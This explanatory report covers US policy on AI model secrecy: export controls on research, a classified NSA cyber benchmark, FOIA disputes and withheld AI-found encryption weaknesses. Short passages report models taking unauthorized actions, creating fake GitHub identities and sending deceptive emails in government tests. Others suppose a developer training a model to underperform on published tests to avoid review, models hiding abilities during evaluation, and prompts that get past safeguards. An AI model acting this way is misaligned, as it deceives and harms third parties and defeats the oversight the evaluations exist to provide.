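The clearest example of cancelled participation is Hewlett-Packard's withdrawal in 2015 from Mobile Pwn2Own, a phone-hacking contest planned for Tokyo that November. HP's Zero Day Initiative bought newly found flaws from researchers and passed them to manufacturers. Trend Micro's *HP Pulls Out of Hacking Contest, Citing Changes to Wassenaar Arrangement* reports that HP was concerned about this immediate transfer of findings from contestant to HP to manufacturer. HP blamed the complexity of getting licences in real time, in a statement quoted in SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*.

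The organizer called this the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording (Ruiu 2015, *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*). He also said that HP's lawyers had spent more than $1 million studying the question (Goodin 2015, *Pwn2Own loses HP as its sponsor amid new cyberweapon restrictions*). HP acted on a legal risk, and none of these accounts mentions a refused licence. The contest returned to Tokyo in October 2016 under Trend Micro, which had bought the Zero Day Initiative. This was more than a year before the exemptions, so the control evidently didn't make the contest impossible. But HP had stayed away even after paying for that much legal advice, which an unpaid researcher could not have afforded.

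The evidence on encryption comes largely from sworn statements in Bernstein's lawsuit. One programmer said the government had found that he broke the rules by posting an encryption program online. Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP, faced a criminal investigation. Junger stated that he had held back some of his work for fear of breaking the rules. This is direct evidence that the rules kept some work from the public, although it comes from people who opposed them. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, Junger also worried that he might not be allowed to admit foreign students to his class.

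This evidence doesn't measure how much research was lost. One way to estimate that is to compare publications by American and foreign cryptographers before and after a rule changed, though researchers who avoided the field entirely would still be hard to count. The Ninth Circuit panel, which thought the rules had chilled scientific expression, also observed that civilian cryptography had blossomed over the previous twenty years, for most of which the software was legally a munition.

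The rules may have moved some work abroad. The OpenBSD project, which develops a free operating system from Canada, kept its encryption work outside the United States and advertised for non-American cryptographers. The encryption software was still available worldwide, but American programmers lost a chance to work on it.

### Weights, access and findings

Export lawyers now face the same arguments about AI, but a model is not much like four pages of source code. An article in Lawfare argues that free-speech protection should not extend to a model's weights, because they only instruct a machine, whereas people use source code to explain ideas to each other. In this respect, weights are closer to object code, and the *Bernstein* panel did not decide whether object code is protected. EFF, which supported Bernstein's lawsuit, disagrees with the article and opposes export controls on language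 models on the principle that code is speech.

*Lawfare*'s argument is persuasive for a commercial model that customers only want to run, but weaker for a model that a scientist publishes as evidence for a claim. If a researcher changes a few weights and claims that this makes the model lie, other scientists need the weights to check the claim, just as cryptographers needed to compile one another's code. *The Open Weight Paradox* overstates how settled the law is when it describes the old protections for code as a genuine constitutional barrier to restricting published weights. *Bernstein* was withdrawn, and *Junger* concerned source code.

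Hosted access is further from the 1990s cases because the user receives only the model's answers, so the argument for protecting access has to rest on those answers. Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that a developer's choices about training data and guardrails are protected in the way an editor's are. If courts agreed, an order like the one in June would restrict speech by Anthropic and reading by its American customers. The government could answer, as Clinton did about encryption, that it was controlling what the software can do. That answer is stronger for an agent that breaks into a network than for a chatbot that explains how networks work.

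A court ruling that protects researchers' right to publish would not restore their access to a model. Bernstein already had his program and only needed permission to share it, whereas researchers studying Fable lost access to the model.

Written findings have the strongest claim to protection. The *Bernstein* panel thought Bernstein's English instructions were even closer to the core of free speech than his code. But ordinary English can now operate a machine, so an official could call a prompt like the Amazon researchers' "fix this code" a tool. Fletcher anticipated this problem in 1999, when she wrote that the government should not gain power over speech merely because computers would soon respond to spoken commands. Her opinion is not binding, but a judge could adopt its reasoning. Test scripts published with a paper would be source code, so *Junger* would be more directly relevant to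 them.

Unpublished findings are the most exposed to export controls, as they were under the intrusion-software rules. If the Chicago researcher finds a prompt that makes a model write a working attack, sending the details to the developer for repair should fall within the 2017 exemption. Sending them to a foreign evaluator who wants to try the same prompt on another company's model might not. If BIS ever adds AI models or ways around their safeguards to its control list, it could exempt exchanges between evaluators from the start. The narrower 2017 exemption for security researchers took four years to negotiate and another four to reach American law.

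## Executive Order 14409: classified tests for frontier models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic. The order addresses the same danger as the letter but is milder. It invites developers to let the government test models with strong hacking abilities before outside organizations use them. The tests are classified, so independent researchers can't find out how well a model must perform to come under the order. Officials have also refused to publish the rules for taking part.

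### What section 3 sets up

The order is public. In section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump gave several departments 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process", or set of secret tests, for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a *covered frontier model*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides whether a model meets it after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others.

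The category depends only on hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a dangerous biological virus but was poor at finding software flaws would not be covered.

The same section told officials to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under this framework, the Californian company from the earlier example could ask the government whether its finished model is covered. If it is, the company could give officials access for up to 30 days, then work with them to choose *trusted partners*. These might be banks or power companies, which would use the model early to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

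The 30 days come before the release to those partners, not before the public launch, and the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does. If officials used all 30 days and the partners then had the model for six weeks, the public would get it on 12 May. A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

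Under the final clause of Section 3, nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Under a later clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer that thought the NSA had wrongly decided that its model was covered could not sue under the order, though it could decline to take part.

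### Who may see a classified test

The main rules on classification come from Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. An authorized official can classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it and it concerns certain subjects, such as intelligence methods, weaknesses in important systems, and scientific matters related to national security. The official must also be able to describe the damage that disclosure could cause. The level is confidential for "damage", secret for "serious damage" and top secret for "exceptionally grave damage".

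Officials may not classify information to hide mistakes, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition, nor may they classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. A secret set of hacking tests run by the NSA falls easily within the subjects they may classify.

A person needs a *clearance* to see classified information, which the government grants after investigating matters such as finances, criminal record and foreign contacts. An agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor the person, and foreign nationals are generally not eligible. The person must also sign a non-disclosure agreement and have a *need to know*, which means officials have decided that the person requires that particular information for an authorized government task. A professor with a top-secret clearance for satellite work could not use it to read the NSA's benchmark out of scientific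 interest.

This makes it practically impossible for most outsiders to check a result. Suppose the benchmark contains 200 hacking tasks and the threshold is 60%. The Californian company's model solves 118 of them, or 59%, and officials decide it isn't covered. With only 200 tasks, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so the model's true success rate could easily be above the threshold. The score might also rise if testers gave the model more attempts or better tools. A researcher who knew these figures could argue officials should repeat the test. Without a clearance, the researcher wouldn't know the score, the threshold or the number of tasks, and might not even know officials had tested the model.

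People with lawful access to classified information can formally challenge its classification. Outsiders can ask the agency to review the material for declassification, but they have to argue without having read it. Researchers who get cleared can examine the evidence, but they generally must submit what they write about it for official review before publishing, so they lose much of their independence.

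The order directs officials to share assessments with developers "and researchers as appropriate". Officials could use this provision to give researchers unclassified summaries or to sponsor some for security clearances. But the order doesn't define "as appropriate", and unlike the EU AI Act, it doesn't require officials to publish even a list of covered models.

### The case for secrecy

A realistic hacking test may contain working attacks or flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Publishing it would give these to criminals. Even a table of scores could help them, because it would show which model to use against which kind of target. The threshold might also reveal which attacks American officials think their own networks can withstand.

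A published test is also easier to game. A developer that wanted a low score to avoid the government's review could train its model to fail the published tasks while leaving the underlying skill mostly intact. Keeping the tasks secret makes this harder, though a developer could still train a model to refuse anything resembling an attack. The testers would then need a helpful-only version of the model, one that hasn't been trained to refuse.

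These are good reasons for hiding the tasks, and perhaps the exact threshold, but they don't explain why officials would hide the procedure. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

An article in Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, suggests a compromise modeled on export controls for computer hardware, which use public measures such as processor speed to show what is covered. Officials could keep the hacking tests classified but publish a rough screen, based on compute or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review. A compute screen would have the same faults as other compute thresholds, but they would matter less here because the screen would only decide which models to test.

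### The framework that companies saw

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete. The next day, officials reviewed it at the White House with a larger group that also included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish it. A White House official acknowledged that the framework was not classified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

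*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes leaked details of the framework. It reportedly applies to closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that present national-security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said that neither idea was clearly defined. Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. A mixed group of officials then reviews it in a secure environment that records who uses it. Employees would also have limited access to the model during the review, and Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If that is right, the framework restricts the internal use of an unreleased model, which product law does not cover and the EU AI Act may not cover either.

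The framework appears to leave out models whose weights the developer publishes. This is a serious gap, because a review before release is most valuable when nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. It also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry American officials most, though their developers would have had little reason to volunteer. Some smaller American companies feared that the exclusion would lead customers to prefer closed models that the government had reviewed.

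On 9 September, 28 organizations sent Trump a letter asking him to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, described its support as unusually broad. The signatories included the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the progressive Center for American Progress. The 28 organizations accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts but wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public. They also argued that Congress needed to see the framework to write a law on frontier AI.

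### The disclosure lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had already requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, and had sued four agencies on 1 September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) seeks the framework's text, the names of the participants, the criteria for choosing trusted partners and the legal authority for the scheme, but not the classified benchmark or threshold.

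The complaint compares this secrecy with the response to the Hugging Face breach. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research had published a separate analysis based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. But evaluators trying to prevent another breach could not tell whether the government tested for the same behaviour. They might spend months building a test that the NSA already had, or wrongly assume that it had one.

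The government at first seemed cooperative, and by mid-September it had produced 132 pages of records. The AI critic Marcus (2026) shared the first page in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* and wrote that the framework had been revealed only "very partly". On 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials then declined to produce the key documents, despite an agreement that month.

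Their letter of 30 October covers 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withholds every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which summarizes the letter and its index:

| Withheld record | Pages | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | Classification, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and internal deliberation |
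| Draft executive order of 24 May, which the government cites for the scheme's legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners were cleared | 46 | Classification, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

The first row is hard to reconcile with what the White House official said in August. FOIA's exemption for national security protects only properly classified information, so a document that really was unclassified in August could not have qualified at that time. Officials may have classified it later, which the rules sometimes allow even after a request arrives. The letter also uses the phrase "grave damage", which does not exactly match either the secret or the top-secret standard.

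The claim of internal deliberation looks weaker. In *NLRB v. Sears* (1975), the Supreme Court held that this exemption protects the advice that leads to a decision but not the policy an agency finally adopts. In a 2001 case, it also refused to treat letters between an agency and outside parties with their own interests as internal. Here, officials adopted the framework and showed it to several companies. But Protect Democracy would have to defeat all three grounds to get the full text, and judges usually defer to the government on classification. Judges can still order an agency to release any parts of a document that can be safely separated, but according to the letter, these records have none.

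As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims. The framework's text was still secret three months after companies reviewed it, and the main public facts about it were its title, date and length.

### Who got the models first

The index shows that the government has been approving trusted partners. The 28 messages run from 25 June to 17 September, slightly more than two a week, and name partners "cleared" for access to a covered model before its release. The government says it took the names from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director. So developers apparently proposed customers, and officials told them which ones could have access. The messages began five weeks before the date on the framework, while Commerce's export order against Anthropic was still in force.

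This supports a July CNBC report, relayed by Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. Two people familiar with the matter said the administration was dictating which organizations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had run their own early-access programmes, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, and now needed the government's approval for their partner lists. The White House said participation was voluntary, which CNBC's sources disputed.

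Officials have a reason to care about the list because a thief who wanted a powerful hacking model would look for the partner with the weakest security, and every extra partner gives the thief another chance. That risk is also a reason to keep partners' names secret, but not the criteria for choosing them. Without published criteria, a hospital network that didn't get access can't tell whether officials considered it too insecure or too unimportant, or never saw its name.

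Early access can also be worth a lot of money. If two security companies sell similar products and only one can use a new model for six weeks, that company may find flaws its rival can't. Secret criteria make it hard to detect favouritism. Independent researchers who want to publish a model's faults may also find it difficult to qualify, because the order defines the purpose of early access as secure innovation and the protection of critical infrastructure.

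### The request about British testers

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to British testers until the United States had reviewed them. Politico reported the request, citing a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters (*White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Officials wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Stan quotes a simpler explanation, "Because they're American companies" (*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026).

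The request would have shortened AISI's testing time even if the American review finished on time. Suppose a developer finishes a model 44 days before launch. AISI would have all 44 days if both governments started at once, but only 14 if the Americans went first and took 30, well short of the 20 business days in the European code of practice. The British tests would then probably be rushed or end after the launch.

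It would also have affected what the public learns, because AISI publishes some of its findings. In August it reported that Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its cybersecurity tests, as Nolan recounts. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there. AISI had given them internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the tests don't indicate how often ordinary users would encounter this behavior. The findings still showed other evaluators what to guard against. If the NSA had found the same behavior in a classified test, it might not have been able to warn them.

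The administration soon reversed the request, allowing American developers to give AISI models before release again, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). If officials had already made the request when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it might explain why the company did so without early British tests. Either way, an informal request was apparently enough to put AISI's early access at risk, and a private decision restored it.

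### Can a voluntary scheme work as a licence?

Lawyers questioned how voluntary the order was as soon as Trump signed it. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called it voluntary in form but pointed to the classified benchmarks and the government-managed review. A commentary on the legal analysis site Mondaq suggested that taking part might become almost mandatory, because a company that refused would risk its reputation and invite national-security scrutiny.

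The clause against licensing doesn't remove that risk. It says only that *section 3* doesn't authorize a licence requirement, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. So Commerce could still send an is-informed letter to a developer that declined a review, as the head of its export-control bureau hinted in July.

The threat has limits. Given the legal doubts about the June order, a developer with enough money could challenge a similar one in court. The threat also applies mainly to large American companies with closed models and government customers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short to identify the risks.

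For companies that feel they can't refuse, the scheme may be worse than an actual licence. A licensing law would normally provide for published standards, a deadline, reasons for any refusal and a right of appeal. Tech Policy Press compares the scheme with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, which all involve some mixture of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or independent experts can eventually examine. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

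That description fits early access better than public release. The 28 messages show officials clearing individual partners, which is very close to issuing permits. There is less evidence that the framework lets them veto a launch. But if a developer agrees to wait for their review, raising new concerns on day 29 could have much the same effect as a veto.

### Cleared assessors and shared powers

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it. Nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch an error. The paper proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute,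 are non-profit laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts. Several already do cybersecurity work for the agencies named in the order and have secure facilities and suitable staff.

Under this plan, one of these centres would check the evidence before cleared federal officials made the final decision. In the example of the 200 hacking tasks, its staff could see that 59% was too close to the threshold and recommend a second test. The government's programme for approving cloud services already uses outside assessors in a similar way. The extra step would take time in a review that lasts only 30 days, but the federation thinks the delay would be manageable because the contracts and buildings already exist.

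These assessors would be more independent of developers than the auditors in the September accord, because their contracts restrict outside work and developers wouldn't pay them. They would be less independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them and already funds several of them. They also couldn't publish classified findings. The plan would probably catch technical mistakes, but an assessor that thought officials were protecting a favoured company would have few people it could report this to.

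The federation's other proposal would help outsiders more directly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organization does. For example, a partner might have to maintain software that hospitals rely on and show that it can repair a serious flaw within a week. A rejected applicant could then see what to improve, and a journalist could ask why a company that plainly didn't qualify had received a model. If the criteria included safety evaluation, independent researchers could apply too.

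Anton Leicht, who criticized the use of product law for AI, favours sharing security powers among several institutions. The June order shows why that might help. The NSA judges the model, the White House's cyber office handles the partner list, and Commerce can threaten an export order, but all three answer to the president. By consulting one another, they may catch a technical error, but that offers little protection if the president wants to reward or punish a company.

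A more effective division would include bodies the president can't direct. Congress's intelligence committees could receive the benchmark results and the reasons for each partner decision. A court could hear a developer's complaint in private. The court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance already works mostly in secret and can appoint cleared outside lawyers and technical experts to argue points the government might leave out. A similar court for AI could let an independent researcher challenge a test result without publishing the test.

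Sharing powers has drawbacks, since more people would know the secrets and a review could take longer. In an emergency, officials might have to impose a restriction before a committee or a judge had seen the evidence. Congress could allow this but have the restriction end after a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, unless the second institution approved it.

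## The December 2026 cryptography findings: secrecy in private research

The NSA can classify its own hacking tests, but the US government has much less power over research a private company does for itself. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on encryption that any cryptographer could check. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their models had found weaknesses in encryption now in use, but they didn't say which kinds were weak or how an attack would work.

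Most encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem. A large quantum computer could solve both, so the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued *post-quantum* standards to replace RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Two of these standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

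### The papers that outsiders could check

An internal version of Anthropic's model Claude found the November results. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that one of the four papers describes how a quantum computer could attack lattice encryption and the other three support the encryption's security. On 16 November, Anthropic sent the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers. It also showed the results to the US government before publication.

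The attack is important because it means that enlarging the lattice's building blocks would add much less security than cryptographers had believed. If an attack needed about 2ⁿ operations, where *n* is the size of each block, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would raise the number of operations from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹², leaving out constants. If it needed *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*, which is closer to how the new attack behaves, the number would rise only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹.

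The constants make the attack impractical for now. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. These standards also gain strength by adding blocks while keeping *n* at 256, so the slower growth doesn't apply to them directly. CIRG expected someone to improve the attack soon, but still recommended continuing the move to post-quantum encryption.

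Others could test these conclusions. Three independent researchers confirmed the attack to NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). NIST (2026) assessed the results and said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. A cryptographer who doubted CIRG's cost estimate could make another from the same papers.

Outsiders were less able to check what the model had failed to find. Anthropic said it had found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, but that is reassuring only if the model searched hard. CIRG therefore asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack, and how much effort they had spent on each. An independent safety researcher would want the same record for a test of any other dangerous ability.

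### The findings that outsiders could not check

On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that they had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. They said the flaws were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and did not come from the lattice papers. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

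Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave the clearest confirmation from outside the United States. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid. But the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred questions about the discoverer's identity to the NSA. The confirmation is good evidence that the discovery is real, but it doesn't let anyone else judge how serious the discovery is. NIST's statement of confidence doesn't help either, because it concerned the results Anthropic had reported publicly.

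Outside experts had to guess which algorithms were weak. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. RSA might still serve as a stopgap. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a post by Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

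Valsorda drew the inference from guidance in which the NSA told operators to find and remove several widely used algorithms but suggested larger versions of RSA as a temporary measure. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, pointed out that the NSA didn't describe those algorithms as broken in the guidance, and that none of them is approved for US national security systems. The NSA might therefore have been enforcing an existing rule. A hospital deciding which of its systems to replace first had no way to tell which explanation was correct.

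### Does delay protect anyone?

The case for withholding the method is that the weakness will take years to fix. Engineers have to replace the encryption in browsers, bank systems, industrial equipment and much else, sometimes with new hardware, because a software patch can't repair a mathematical weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own encryption by the middle of 2027. US agencies have until 2030 or 2031 for their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest. If the companies published a working attack now, criminals could use it long before most of that work was done.

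Secrecy also protects old messages, which new encryption can't do. A spy agency that recorded a diplomat's encrypted messages in 2024 can read them as soon as it has a suitable attack.

But this protection lasts only until someone else finds the weakness. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others can too. A source in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, said some estimates put Chinese models about 90 days behind American ones. If a rival caught up 90 days after the joint statement, it could have the attack in early March, almost four months before the two companies had replaced their own encryption. It might take longer, since a rival with a capable model would still have to look in the right place, but every rival could learn from the announcement that there was something to find.

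Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to justify than withholding the method. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warns that people who don't know which algorithms are weak may rush to replace everything, which costs more and can cause outages. The names would help attackers choose a target, but Valsorda published a plausible guess at them on the day of the NSA's announcement.

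The companies could also have proved more without revealing their method. If the attack is practical, they could have broken a test key that outside cryptographers had generated and published the answer. If it is only theoretical, they could have published a hash, or short fingerprint, of their unpublished paper. Once the paper came out, anyone could use the hash to confirm that the companies hadn't changed it.

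### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government keep some private research secret, even research it didn't fund. When someone applies for a patent, the Patent Office can show the application to defence agencies. If an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order normally lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly. An inventor under an order can ask for compensation. An inventor who violates the order can lose the right to a patent and spend up to two years in prison.

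Several thousand of these secrecy orders are in force, most on inventions the government sponsored. But the act depends on a patent application, so a company that never files one can't receive a secrecy order. Anthropic and OpenAI would have little reason to patent a way of breaking encryption, and American courts don't allow patents on mathematics as such.

Even when the act applies, it works badly for ideas that have already spread. In January 1987 the Patent Office issued a secrecy order on a method that lets a person prove knowledge of a secret without revealing it. The inventors, Adi Shamir, Amos Fiat and Uriel Feige, worked in Israel and had already lectured on the method abroad. The government soon withdrew the order, which had required them to warn every American who had heard about the method.

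### Restricted data and the hydrogen bomb

The Atomic Energy Act goes further because it restricts information without an official's order. It defines *restricted data* as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. This data stays restricted unless the government declassifies it. Lawyers call it "born secret", and the government has argued that this includes ideas private citizens work out for themselves.

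In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), the government tried to enforce that view against a magazine. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, had used public sources and interviews to work out the main principles of the hydrogen bomb. The Energy Department offered to help rewrite his article without the secrets. The editors refused, and the government sued.

Judge Robert Warren stopped publication of the article. He accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He also reasoned that the Atomic Energy Act expressly allowed such an injunction. No similar law had supported the government in 1971, when the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

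The injunction failed because someone else disclosed much the same design while the magazine was appealing. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons, explained it in a letter that a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed on 16 September 1979. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine published Morland's article that autumn.

No appeals court decided whether "born secret" can lawfully apply to a private person's own work. The case shows that a judge may stop publication for about six months when the subject is nuclear weapons and a statute allows it. It is a much weaker precedent for blocking a paper on encryption, because Congress has never passed a similar law for mathematics.

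### The NSA and the cryptographers

The NSA confronted this gap in the 1970s, when university researchers began publishing encryption methods that might resist its codebreakers. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that papers at its upcoming conference might violate export rules. Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor, spoke there anyway. On a lawyer's advice, he also presented his students' work, because Stanford could defend a professor more easily than students.

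The next year, at the NSA's request, the Patent Office put secrecy orders on two encryption inventions. One was by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and the other was a voice scrambler designed by a group in Seattle. The inventors protested publicly, and the government lifted both orders within months.

The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, then looked for an agreement. In 1981, a study group organized by the American Council on Education recommended voluntary prepublication review. Cryptographers would send papers to the NSA before publishing them, and the NSA could ask for changes. If the two sides disagreed, an advisory committee would give its opinion, but the author would decide. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought the NSA had not shown that open research did any harm.

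Some researchers sent the NSA their papers during the 1980s, and the agency asked for few changes. The arrangement faded as the field grew and more of the work took place abroad. A dispute in 1989 showed the arrangement's weakness. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on fast encryption by Ralph Merkle, one of its scientists, and Xerox agreed. John Gilmore, a programmer who later helped found the EFF, obtained a copy and posted it online. Merkle presented the work at a conference the following year.

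Xerox's decision is more relevant to December 2026 than the professors' resistance. A company that depends on the government's goodwill has more reason to agree to an informal request than a tenured academic does, and its employees generally can't publish without its permission.

### Could these rules cover AI safety findings?

Most AI safety findings fall outside all three arrangements. If an independent researcher discovers that a model hides its abilities during tests, they probably won't apply for a patent, the finding has nothing to do with nuclear weapons, and nobody has to send the NSA a draft. A developer who applies to patent a new monitoring method might receive a secrecy order, but that is a much narrower risk.

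Testing models for nuclear weapons knowledge is the main exception. If a researcher persuades a model to produce an accurate design for part of a nuclear bomb, the transcript may contain restricted data, even if neither the researcher nor the developer has seen a government secret. The researcher could probably report that the safeguard failed, but not safely publish the answer that proves it. Independent researchers therefore have good reason to leave such tests to government specialists with security clearances, as Anthropic has done in part by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration.

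Ordinary classification requires government ownership or control of the information. The NSA can therefore classify its own analysis of a company's discovery, but a company doesn't obviously give up control of its work by reporting it. Export controls might stop the company from sharing an unpublished method with foreigners.

The NSA's new proposals could change this considerably. Reuters reports that the agency is considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, and a "first look" at any significant findings. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

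A clearance would give the NSA more control than it had under the 1981 arrangement, because official review before publication would usually be compulsory. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer give up the profits from a book he had published without review, although the government didn't claim the book contained classified information. A cryptographer who accepted a clearance to work at Anthropic could therefore lose the freedom to ignore the NSA's advice. Foreign cryptographers might not get clearances, and one of Reuters' sources said some feared losing access to their own work.

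The NSA is also considering limits on what commercial AI users can do. Anthropic and OpenAI are already adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used encryption. An outside cryptographer could still publish freely, but might no longer have the best tool for checking whether an algorithm is safe.

### Was the secrecy ordered or chosen?

The public evidence suggests that the companies chose to withhold the findings after consulting the government. Anthropic and OpenAI describe "close consultation on what to disclose and when", and present withholding their methods as their own decision. No secrecy order, injunction or classification order covering the companies' work has become public, though such an order could itself be secret.

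The companies seem to have had less choice about stopping further research. Reuters' sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, and that Anthropic had been waiting since October. Soghoian writes that the NSA "shut down" the work, a stronger claim than Reuters reported. Under the 1981 arrangement, by contrast, researchers finished their papers before the NSA saw them.

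The companies' public remarks suggest that they accepted secrecy about their findings more readily than the pause in further research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. But in the joint statement, the companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser in warning that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

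## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

Anthropic reportedly paused its cryptography research when the NSA asked it to. Earlier in 2026, it had refused a demand from the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a *supply-chain risk*. The term comes from procurement law, the rules for government purchasing. An agency can use the designation to keep a supplier's products out of its systems because someone might tamper with them.

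### How the negotiations failed

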